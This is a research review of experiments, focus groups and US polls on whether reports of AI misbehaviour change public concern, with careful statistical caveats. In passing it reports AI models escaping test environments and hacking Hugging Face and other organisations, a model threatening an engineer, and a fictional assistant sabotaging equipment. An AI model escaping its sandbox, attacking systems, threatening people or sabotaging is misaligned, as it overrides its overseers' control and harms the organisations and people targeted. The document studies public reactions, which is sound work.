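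Little is known about how long these effects last. The most relevant evidence comes from Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), in which reading a long essay about AI risk moved people's opinions by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. The experiment took place years before most people had used a chatbot, and the essays made a general case instead of reporting an event.

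### Human-like wording

Reports of misalignment often use verbs that normally describe people, such as "threatens", "lies" or "schemes". Kasperson and colleagues thought that symbolic connotations could amplify a risk, so this language might itself cause some of the alarm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording changes what people believe about AI.

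The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who had passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. For each technology, one version described it in human terms and the other avoided them. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

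Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a chatbot sending a customer to a closed restaurant. They also rated statements about loss of control, for example that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI system. Other questions covered jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

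Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording made no difference as they are if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, rather than just failing to find one.

When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control and the AI system's responsibility. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the results on loss of control and the AI's responsibility were also inconclusive. The evidence against an effect is therefore weaker for language models, which feature in most AI safety findings.

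The evidence also comes from calm articles that explained how AI works and took no side, so replacing "think" with "mechanisms" changed their tone only slightly. A report that a model threatened an engineer could be different, because the human-like verb "threatened" describes the misbehaviour itself. An editor could instead write that the model produced text containing a threat, but nobody has tested whether readers would find that less alarming.

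Hou and colleagues added a fifth group of 97 people to check that a single reading session could change views at all. This group read unedited extracts about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Their views of how responsible users and developers are for harm from AI changed little or not at all.

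The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because this text seemed especially likely to raise that fear. The group may have been too small to show a change, or the questions may have hidden one. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If people found the later statements less plausible, their agreement could have stayed level even though their fear had grown. The result on safety testing has the same weakness, since the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The result on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

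The published test compares the 97 people in the fifth group only with their own earlier answers. It shows that their views changed during the session, but it doesn't use the main advantage of a randomised experiment, which is comparison between groups. The other four groups answered the same sets of questions, so comparing their changes with the fifth group's would help to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the questions.

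### A talk at Harvard

A study of a public event at Harvard University had the same weakness and a much less typical audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

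Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants gave the same answer both times.

The median jumped because participants chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, and Kestin and Soares represent each range by its midpoint. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. When the median is close to a boundary between ranges, a few people changing their answers can move it by 20 points, so the mean is a better measure of how much the audience's views changed.

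The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may change their views most because more of what they hear is new to them, though the Slate Star Codex experiment found a similar effect whether or not people already knew the subject. The Harvard participants also rated their familiarity only after the event, which could have changed how much they thought they had known, and the fall among the experts comes from two people.

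Only 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and they had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Without a control group, the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure in the room or of answering the same questions twice. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The results show how one interested audience responded to a long argument by an advocate, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect on the wider public.

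### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to prediction 2, that an incident moves people more than a test result or a warning. Engagious, an American research firm, ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they follow a message to show which parts they like.

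The first-round message argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked others. According to Engagious, the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

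The theory predicts this. An incident people have not heard of can have high signal value, especially if it makes them think that something they regarded as fiction can happen. Participants in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

However, the comparison between the rounds is not an experiment, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident. It held each round with different people, in different weeks of a summer when AI was in the news. Participants in August could have reacted differently from those in July even to the original message.

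Engagious also replaced the script's argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which probably explains some of the references to films. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive to what followed.

Even if the incident did cause the improvement, it differed from the warnings in several ways that could explain why. The executives predicted a catastrophe, while the account described something an AI system had already done. The warnings also depended on trust in the three executives, who profit from AI. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives without doubting the danger, and the same warning from a local expert or a military officer might have persuaded them.

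The summary gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers cannot judge how large the "sizable" effect was. Engagious wanted a message that would win support for safety regulation, and its report advises on how to create one. That is a legitimate aim, and the firm reports which messages failed. But because of that aim, the researchers revised the material to make it persuasive instead of holding it constant to test why it worked.

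Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the AI Impacts poll, an argument from expert opinion was the least effective of 11 at raising estimates, which fits the poor result for the executives. But that argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent. A reader of the results suggested that the lower figure had pulled people's answers down. Existential risk was the weakest theme in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people.

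The Clearer Thinking experiment fits less well with the idea that real events persuade people. Its longer descriptions included several real events, such as scammers cloning the voices of people's children and a Russian campaign that used AI bots to impersonate Americans, but these examples hardly increased concern. However, they mostly involved people misusing AI, and many participants had probably heard of similar cases, so both results could be consistent with signal value. A direct test would have to vary how surprising the incident is.

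### The experiment that is missing

No randomised study seems to have isolated the effect of showing people an actual misalignment finding, for example by giving one group Anthropic's blackmail results and another group an unrelated report. Hou and colleagues cite that research, but none of their comparisons measures its effect on readers.

The closest substitute is a pair of experiments by Manoli and colleagues, in which people read a fictional story about an AI office assistant that sabotaged company equipment. The story described something an AI had done rather than something AI might do. In the second experiment, the sabotage raised ratings of how likely AIs in general are to behave immorally from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale. This is a much larger change than the headlines produced, although the scales measure different things.

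Manoli and colleagues found that participants generalised further from an AI's offence than from a human's, but still thought better of AIs than of humans. In one experiment, participants who read about an AI saboteur rated AIs as less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than those who read about a human saboteur rated humans (4.15). They also rated the AI saboteur itself less harshly than the human one (5.17 against 5.58).

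These results are limited evidence about reactions to safety findings because the questions were about morality, not danger. The researchers also excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited for failing to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI. Excluding them is sensible in an experiment, but people who are confused by a real news story still form opinions about it.

A study of real findings would need to be large. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, which is a plausible guess, researchers need roughly 16 × 1.1² ÷ *d*² people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.28, as in the first study by Hoes and Gilardi, this is about 250 people. But predictions 1 and 2 compare two alarming reports, so the difference is likely to be smaller than between a report and no report. If it is 0.14,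 each group needs about 1,000 people.

### Predictions 1 and 2

Prediction 1, that deception or loss of control alarms people more than an ordinary error that does equal harm, remains untested. The sabotage experiments compared sabotage with an uneventful day at work, so the misbehaving assistant also did more harm than the innocent one. The results cannot show whether people reacted to the intention or to the damage, because no version had the assistant damage the equipment by accident. Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise from an algorithm's failure even when no bad intentions are involved, so an accident would probably provoke some of the same reaction as sabotage.

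The AI Impacts poll is slight evidence against the prediction that people find loss of control over AI especially alarming. Arguments about human processes getting out of hand raised probability estimates most, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents, whereas the prediction implies the reverse order. But the differences come from a few dozen people per argument, and the poll measured estimates of probability rather than alarm.

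The evidence for Prediction 2's comparison of incidents with warnings is weak. The Engagious groups responded as predicted, but the second round differed from the first in too many ways to attribute the response to the incident alone. No evidence supports or contradicts the prediction's other comparison, between an incident and a test result. Even a better study of the Hugging Face case could not provide such evidence, because the behaviour began in a test environment and became an incident when the model got out.

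## Did public opinion move after the incidents of 2026?

No experiment has yet compared reactions to a real incident with reactions to a warning, but Americans heard about both within two months in the summer of 2026. Although pollsters were already asking about AI regularly, few asked the same question before and after the first disclosure. Those who did found no rise in concern, though they could have missed a small one. Concern had already grown a good deal in the year before the incidents.

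### What the public was told

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The next day, Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that some AI security experts had long thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether this was it. Other companies soon disclosed their own incidents, which ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covers along with September's warnings from inside the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the OpenAI incident was much larger than people had believed.

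| Date in 2026 | What the public was told |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Anthropic discloses that three of its models hacked into three other organisations during testing |
| Early August | Meta discloses a similar case |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report, and the research institute METR finds that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, not one or two |
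| Early September | Two former Anthropic safety researchers argue publicly that the threat to humanity gets too little attention |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development and warns that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within 6 to 12 months |

Several of these incidents resemble the events that Kasperson and colleagues listed as potentially strong signals in 1988, such as a hazard that spreads beyond its site and insiders who resign for reasons of conscience. The theory therefore predicts a marked reaction. However, some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This may have weakened the signal, because readers could blame the test conditions.

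### Choosing polls that can be compared

A poll's publication date does not reliably show whether it measured opinion before or after 21 July. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Semafor reported that Americans were becoming more negative about AI, but the figures came from a survey that Gallup (2026) and Bentley University conducted from 4 to 11 May. On 18 August, McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center had collected those answers in June, so neither result can reflect the incidents.

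The most careful collection of recent American surveys also mostly describes opinion before the incidents. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data on 16 November, compares five surveys. Quinnipiac conducted its survey in March, Gallup in May and Pew in June, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Only Ipsos, in a survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October, questioned people afterwards. The collection is still good evidence that Americans were more negative than positive about AI.

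Roser included only probability samples, which pollsters draw at random from the population. Quinnipiac phoned randomly generated numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels of people recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked its probability panel the same question.

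Small differences in question wording can also look like changes in opinion. In a YouGov poll (2026) conducted from 9 to 11 May, 71 percent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported 65 percent for a similar question. However, 12 percent of the later sample answered "don't know", while the earlier results included no such group. Among people who gave an opinion, the later figure was 74 percent.

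Polls from different organisations are even harder to compare. In February, 63 percent of the respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave that answer. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported almost the same figure from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 percent. Concern seems stable if the unsure are counted, but leaving them out raises Pew's figure to 75 percent and suggests a drop of 11 points. Neither calculation is a valid measure of change.

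Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions only two months apart, but 39 percent of Gallup's respondents thought AI does more harm than good, compared with 55 percent of Quinnipiac's. Gallup offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent chose it.

### Identical questions, before and after

That leaves very few comparisons. The best probability sample comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Among opt-in polls, YouGov (2026) asked two relevant questions from 29 May to 1 June and repeated them from 25 to 27 July (YouGov, 2026), days after OpenAI's disclosure.

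| Answer | Type of sample | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Probability | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| AI will do more good than harm (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Probability | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | Opt-in | 65% | 63% | −2 |
| Do not trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | Opt-in | 75% | 73% | −2 |
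| Trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | Opt-in | 7% | 11% | +4 |

None of the five changes is in the direction the theory predicts. The two pairs of polls have different weaknesses. YouGov's July poll came so soon after the disclosure that little else can have affected opinion, but many respondents may not have heard the news. The news had time to spread before Quinnipiac's September poll, but Quinnipiac's previous poll was six months earlier, and other events in between could have moved opinion either way.

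Neither pollster's questions were ideal for detecting a reaction to the incidents. A break-in at a technology company has little to do with most people's daily lives, so someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI and still give the same answer to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. YouGov's question about ethical decisions is closer to the subject, but three quarters of people already distrusted AI on this, and an incident could deepen their distrust without changing their answer.

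A question about AI ending humanity would be a better match. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that this concern had risen among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while barely changing among conservatives. But the rise was measured over three years, so it can't be attributed to events in the last two months. YouGov had also found the concern growing between March and June 2025, a year before the incidents.

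One other series showed an increase over a shorter period. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, reported that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. Ipsos conducted the poll online and finished it on 20 September. Both figures date from after OpenAI's disclosure, so the increase cannot measure the first reaction to it. The "new high" is also less remarkable than it sounds, because Reuters and Ipsos had only been asking the question since March.

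### How large a change could these polls detect?

Two polls will give slightly different results even if opinion does not change, because they question different people. To judge whether a difference reflects a change in opinion, readers need to know how large it could be by chance.

Suppose two polls each question 1,400 people, about as many as Quinnipiac did in March, and roughly half give the answer of interest. The standard error of each result, which is its typical distance from the result of asking everyone, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,400), or 1.34 percentage points. The difference between the two polls contains both errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 1.89 points. If opinion has not changed, about 95% of such pairs will differ by less than 1.96 times that figure, or 3.7 points. A smaller difference is therefore not reliable evidence of a shift.

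A real shift of 3.7 points would go undetected about half the time, because chance would make the measured difference fall below the threshold. A shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.3 points, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

Those figures assume that every respondent counts equally, but pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This makes the sample more like the population but the results noisier, because a few people's answers count for more. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. It was 1.67 in the survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), so its 1,320 respondents provided about as much information as 790 people in a simple random sample.

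Quinnipiac's polls seem to have a similar design effect. Its July poll of 963 registered voters, which covered other subjects, had a margin of error of 4.1 points, including the design effect (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.2 points, so the design effect was about 1.7.

The table below shows the calculation for several pairs of surveys. The last row is for a hypothetical repeat of Pew's June survey, which had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

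| Pair of surveys | Difference needed to stand out from chance | Real shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 people each, unweighted | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,400 people each, design effect of 1.67 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| The two YouGov polls | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Two surveys like Pew's | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |

With the weighted threshold, the share of Quinnipiac respondents answering "more harm" fell by 2 points, give or take 4.8, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The polls rule out a large swing against AI, at least on this question, but they cannot show that opinion stayed the same. The three-point rise that Reuters reported is also too small to distinguish from chance if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277.

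The only change in the comparison that stands out is the rise from 7 to 11 percent in people who trust AI to make ethical decisions. This exceeds the threshold of about 2.7 points, which is lower here because sampling noise is smaller for percentages close to zero. But it would be strange if news of AI systems breaking into a company had made people trust AI's ethics more. With several answers to compare, one such result can easily arise by chance. The calculation also treats YouGov's opt-in panel as a random sample. If the panel's bias stays about the same between polls, it will largely cancel out when measuring change, but nobody can be sure that it does.

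### The rise that came earlier

Quinnipiac's method can detect a change in opinion when it is large enough. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. This 11-point rise is well above the threshold for detecting a change, and it ended four months before OpenAI's disclosure. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the net change came from a shrinking undecided group rather than from a loss of optimists.

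In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. In Pew's longer series, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, although Pew introduced the question differently in 2021, with a short definition of AI.

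These trends bear on prediction 4, that concern falls as AI becomes familiar. Gallup's figures fit this prediction until 2025 and then move in the opposite direction. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while expectations of harm also grew. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a large non-probability survey in which half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of those who used it daily. These surveys do not properly test the prediction, because they do not show whether the people whose use grew were the ones who became more worried. But if familiarity does reassure people, other influences outweighed that effect.

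Worry about jobs was probably one reason opinion of AI worsened. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Among employed Americans, the share at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education also rose ten points, to 64 percent. Quinnipiac's March release described views of AI as souring before anyone had heard of the break-in at Hugging Face.

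### What else could explain September's answers?

By the autumn, polls showed that many Americans were worried about AI. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain that it could. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

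These results show opinion at one point in time, so high numbers aren't evidence of a rise. Comparing them with YouGov's poll from around the start of June doesn't show a rise either, because that poll asked a different question. Only 22 percent agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 50 percent disagreed. Someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster should disagree that disaster is certain, so the same person could give both the June answer and the September one without changing their mind. Quinnipiac's question is also easy to agree with, since people can be concerned about a possibility that they think is unlikely.

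Some pollsters saw a rise in concern. YouGov concluded from its poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns about AI were increasing quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described the same trend in Britain. If concern did jump in September, the incidents are only one possible cause.

The executives' warnings are an obvious alternative explanation for the possible increases. Reuters, Politico and YouGov all published polls within about ten days of Amodei's warning, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The timing fits the warnings at least as well as the incidents, because YouGov found no rise in the week after OpenAI's disclosure and the possible increases came almost two months later. Prediction 2, by contrast, implies that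 an incident should move people more than a warning.

However, this is weak evidence against the prediction. METR's finding that the attack was much larger than people had thought came out between the disclosure and the warnings, and may have caused a delayed reaction. The incidents may also have made the warnings more believable. Someone who in June would have dismissed Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents had heard by September that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company. In that case, neither the incidents nor the warnings would have had the same effect alone, and comparing dates can't separate their effects.

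Data centres are another source of hostility to AI that has nothing to do with misalignment. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 60 percent of Americans opposed a new one in their community, and 43 percent opposed it strongly. Almost half thought new data centres were bad for the country, compared with 22 percent who thought they were good. By October, data centres had become prominent in major races for the 3 November midterm elections. Candidates who attack a local data centre can make voters feel worse about AI in general without mentioning an AI system that disobeyed its developers. The affect heuristic implies that this bad feeling could influence voters' answers about other risks.

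The election may also have affected opinion because President Trump opposed slowing AI down, which gave his supporters and opponents a reason to take sides. Concern did differ by party. People continued to worry about jobs too. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to want the government to prioritize protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota said his main concern was job loss, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. People who fear losing jobs and people who fear losing control of AI would give the same answer to a question about whether AI is moving too fast.

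Other AI news broke between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. Kahn and Forlini describe how the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials in April, and how the government briefly imposed export controls on the model in June. If these events had raised concern before July, concern just before OpenAI's disclosure would have been higher than the March figure, and any effect of the incidents would be even smaller than the comparison suggests. If concern had instead fallen in the spring, a rise after July could have returned it to its March level.

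### Concern and attention

The Hugging Face incident could change the opinions only of people who had heard of it, and most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not, weeks after it happened. In contrast, 69 percent of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and focus groups are too small to represent the country, but the companies' calls still seem to have reached many more people than the incident did in its first weeks.

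If many people never heard about the break-in, national polls could miss a substantial effect on those who did. Suppose 40 percent of adults heard about it, and one in ten of them switched to expecting more harm than good from AI. That would be a strong reaction to a single news story, but it would raise the national figure by only four points, which is less than Quinnipiac's polls could reliably detect. The lack of a visible shift may therefore mean that the incident had little signal value, or that too few people heard about it. Social amplification theory allows for both explanations, and a poll would have to ask people what they had heard to distinguish between them.

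People can also hear much more about a subject without becoming more afraid of it. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked an open question about the first type of AI that people think of. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, and 8 percent mentioned robots and science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, the kind of system involved in the incidents. If Pew asked again and many more people named agents, that would show a rise in attention, but it wouldn't show whether those people were also more worried.

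Salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems facing them or their country, can be low even when many people think the risk is serious. In a June 2026 poll for The Argument, an American online magazine, roughly a quarter of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Discussing the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI more salient. The July incidents could have been that crisis, and repeating the question about top issues in August would have been a fair test. Asking people only how concerned they are cannot show whether they have begun to rank AI alongside prices or health care.

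### Following the same people

Two surveys came close to providing much better evidence. Rutgers questioned 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August, so its survey was under way when OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Researchers could compare answers from before and after the disclosure, using the same questions and the same panel. They would have to check that early and late respondents were otherwise alike, because people who answer promptly may differ from those who need reminders. The published results combine answers from the whole period. They show that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent, but not whether any of that rise followed the disclosure.

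The Annenberg survey ended two days too early, but it could be a good baseline because it follows mostly the same people. Of the 1,330 people surveyed in February and March, 1,241 took part again in June and July. This removes much of the noise, because a pessimist in the first survey isn't replaced by an optimist in the second. For example, if people's answers in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, the smallest change that can be distinguished from chance falls from about 5.1 points to 2.8. In a later survey of the same panel, researchers could also ask who had heard about the incidents, then compare how views changed among those who had and those who hadn't.

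## Why do everyday harms worry people more than loss of control?

When people compare loss of control with other harms from AI, they usually rank another harm first. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of a fake video, a lost job or a higher electricity bill rather than a system that its developers can no longer control. Yet the psychometric approach implies that loss of control should worry people most, since it has the qualities that define dread.

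### What people put first

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Both options describe harm to humanity, so the answers show who people worry will cause the harm, but not how large they expect it to be or whether they expect it to affect them personally. Someone who chose humans may have been thinking of phone scams or of a terrorist with an engineered virus. The question also forced a choice, though a person can be very worried about both.

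Participants in Clearer Thinking's study rated 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, without having to choose between them. Travis M. then ranked the concerns by average rating. The table shows some of these averages.

| Concern | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, including fake videos | 1 |
| Scams and manipulation of individuals | 2 |
| Authoritarian control | 3 |
| Loss of jobs | 4 |
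| Autonomous weapons | 6 |
| Ceding more and more control to AIs | 7 |
| Superintelligence | 13 |
| Low-quality AI content | 14 |
| Relationships with AIs | 15 |
| Suffering of AIs | 16 |

The top three concerns all involve people using AI against other people, and they scored clearly higher than almost everything else. Loss of control appears as "ceding control", a gradual handover of decisions, and "superintelligence", an AI with the power to shape civilisation. On average, participants were still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence. Many neighbouring items had averages too close together to rank exactly.

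This ranking does not quite support the idea that everyday harms worry people most. Authoritarian control came third, although most Americans do not live under a government that uses AI to suppress dissent. Low-quality AI content, which people come across all the time, came 14th. "Misuse" describes the top of the list better than "everyday". But the list left out data centres, environmental damage and children's access to unsuitable material, so some everyday harms could not be ranked.

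### Seismic's survey and message test

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has made the strongest case that talk of extinction does not engage the public. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It published the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which it said identified the five groups of people closest to taking civic action on AI. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But when asked about particular effects of AI, 60 percent were concerned about relationships and 57 percent about jobs.

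*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic employees wrote with two colleagues from other organisations, reports a message test from October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so a typical participant saw each message three or four times.

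Of the six messages, the one about jobs ranked first and the one about children second. The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while participants more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and the paper's summary puts it last "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

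This method measures only how messages compare with one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero, the neutral point.

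The test measured what would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition, rather than how dangerous they think something is. The AI Impacts poll showed that people can find an argument compelling without raising their estimate of the danger. The researchers' aims also call for some caution, since they want policies against catastrophic risk and think that talking about jobs and children is a better way to get them.

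### Failures people have seen

When people describe AI's failings in their own words, they mostly describe what they have seen on their screens. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half were told only what the user wanted, such as a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The other half were also told what did go wrong, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with nuts.

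Among the answers from people who had to think of a failure themselves, about 28 percent mentioned poor output and 27 percent mentioned invented information. Few mentioned malicious use. When asked more generally about AI's impact, people most often complained about job losses (13 percent), environmental damage (12 percent) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10 percent).

The design made some of these answers likely. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves using a chatbot, and few people imagine themselves using one to do harm. A chatbot that writes text also gives people less reason to think of runaway AI than an agent with access to a company's systems would. And 93 percent of the participants used generative AI, far more than in the general population. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, found a wider mix of concerns.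 The main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. "Control" could mean control over the companies or over the AI systems.

AI did not rank high among global risks before chatbots became popular, either. In an American survey from 2018–19, whose results are in *Appendix C*, respondents judged 15 risks. They gave harm from AI a 45 percent chance of occurring, the joint lowest figure, and the second-lowest score for impact. Weapons of mass destruction seemed nearly as unlikely, at 49 percent, but had the highest impact score. Respondents therefore saw these weapons roughly as people see a dreaded hazard, as unlikely but terrible, while they considered harm from AI unlikely and not especially terrible. These figures are too old to show what people think in 2026.

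### Four explanations

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs. This may weaken some messages, but it cannot explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about existential risk. Nor can it explain why children were one of the most effective themes, even though participants in focus groups about children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two young people whose deaths news reports had linked to chatbots.

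For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the reasons given by the 31 percent who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
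|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
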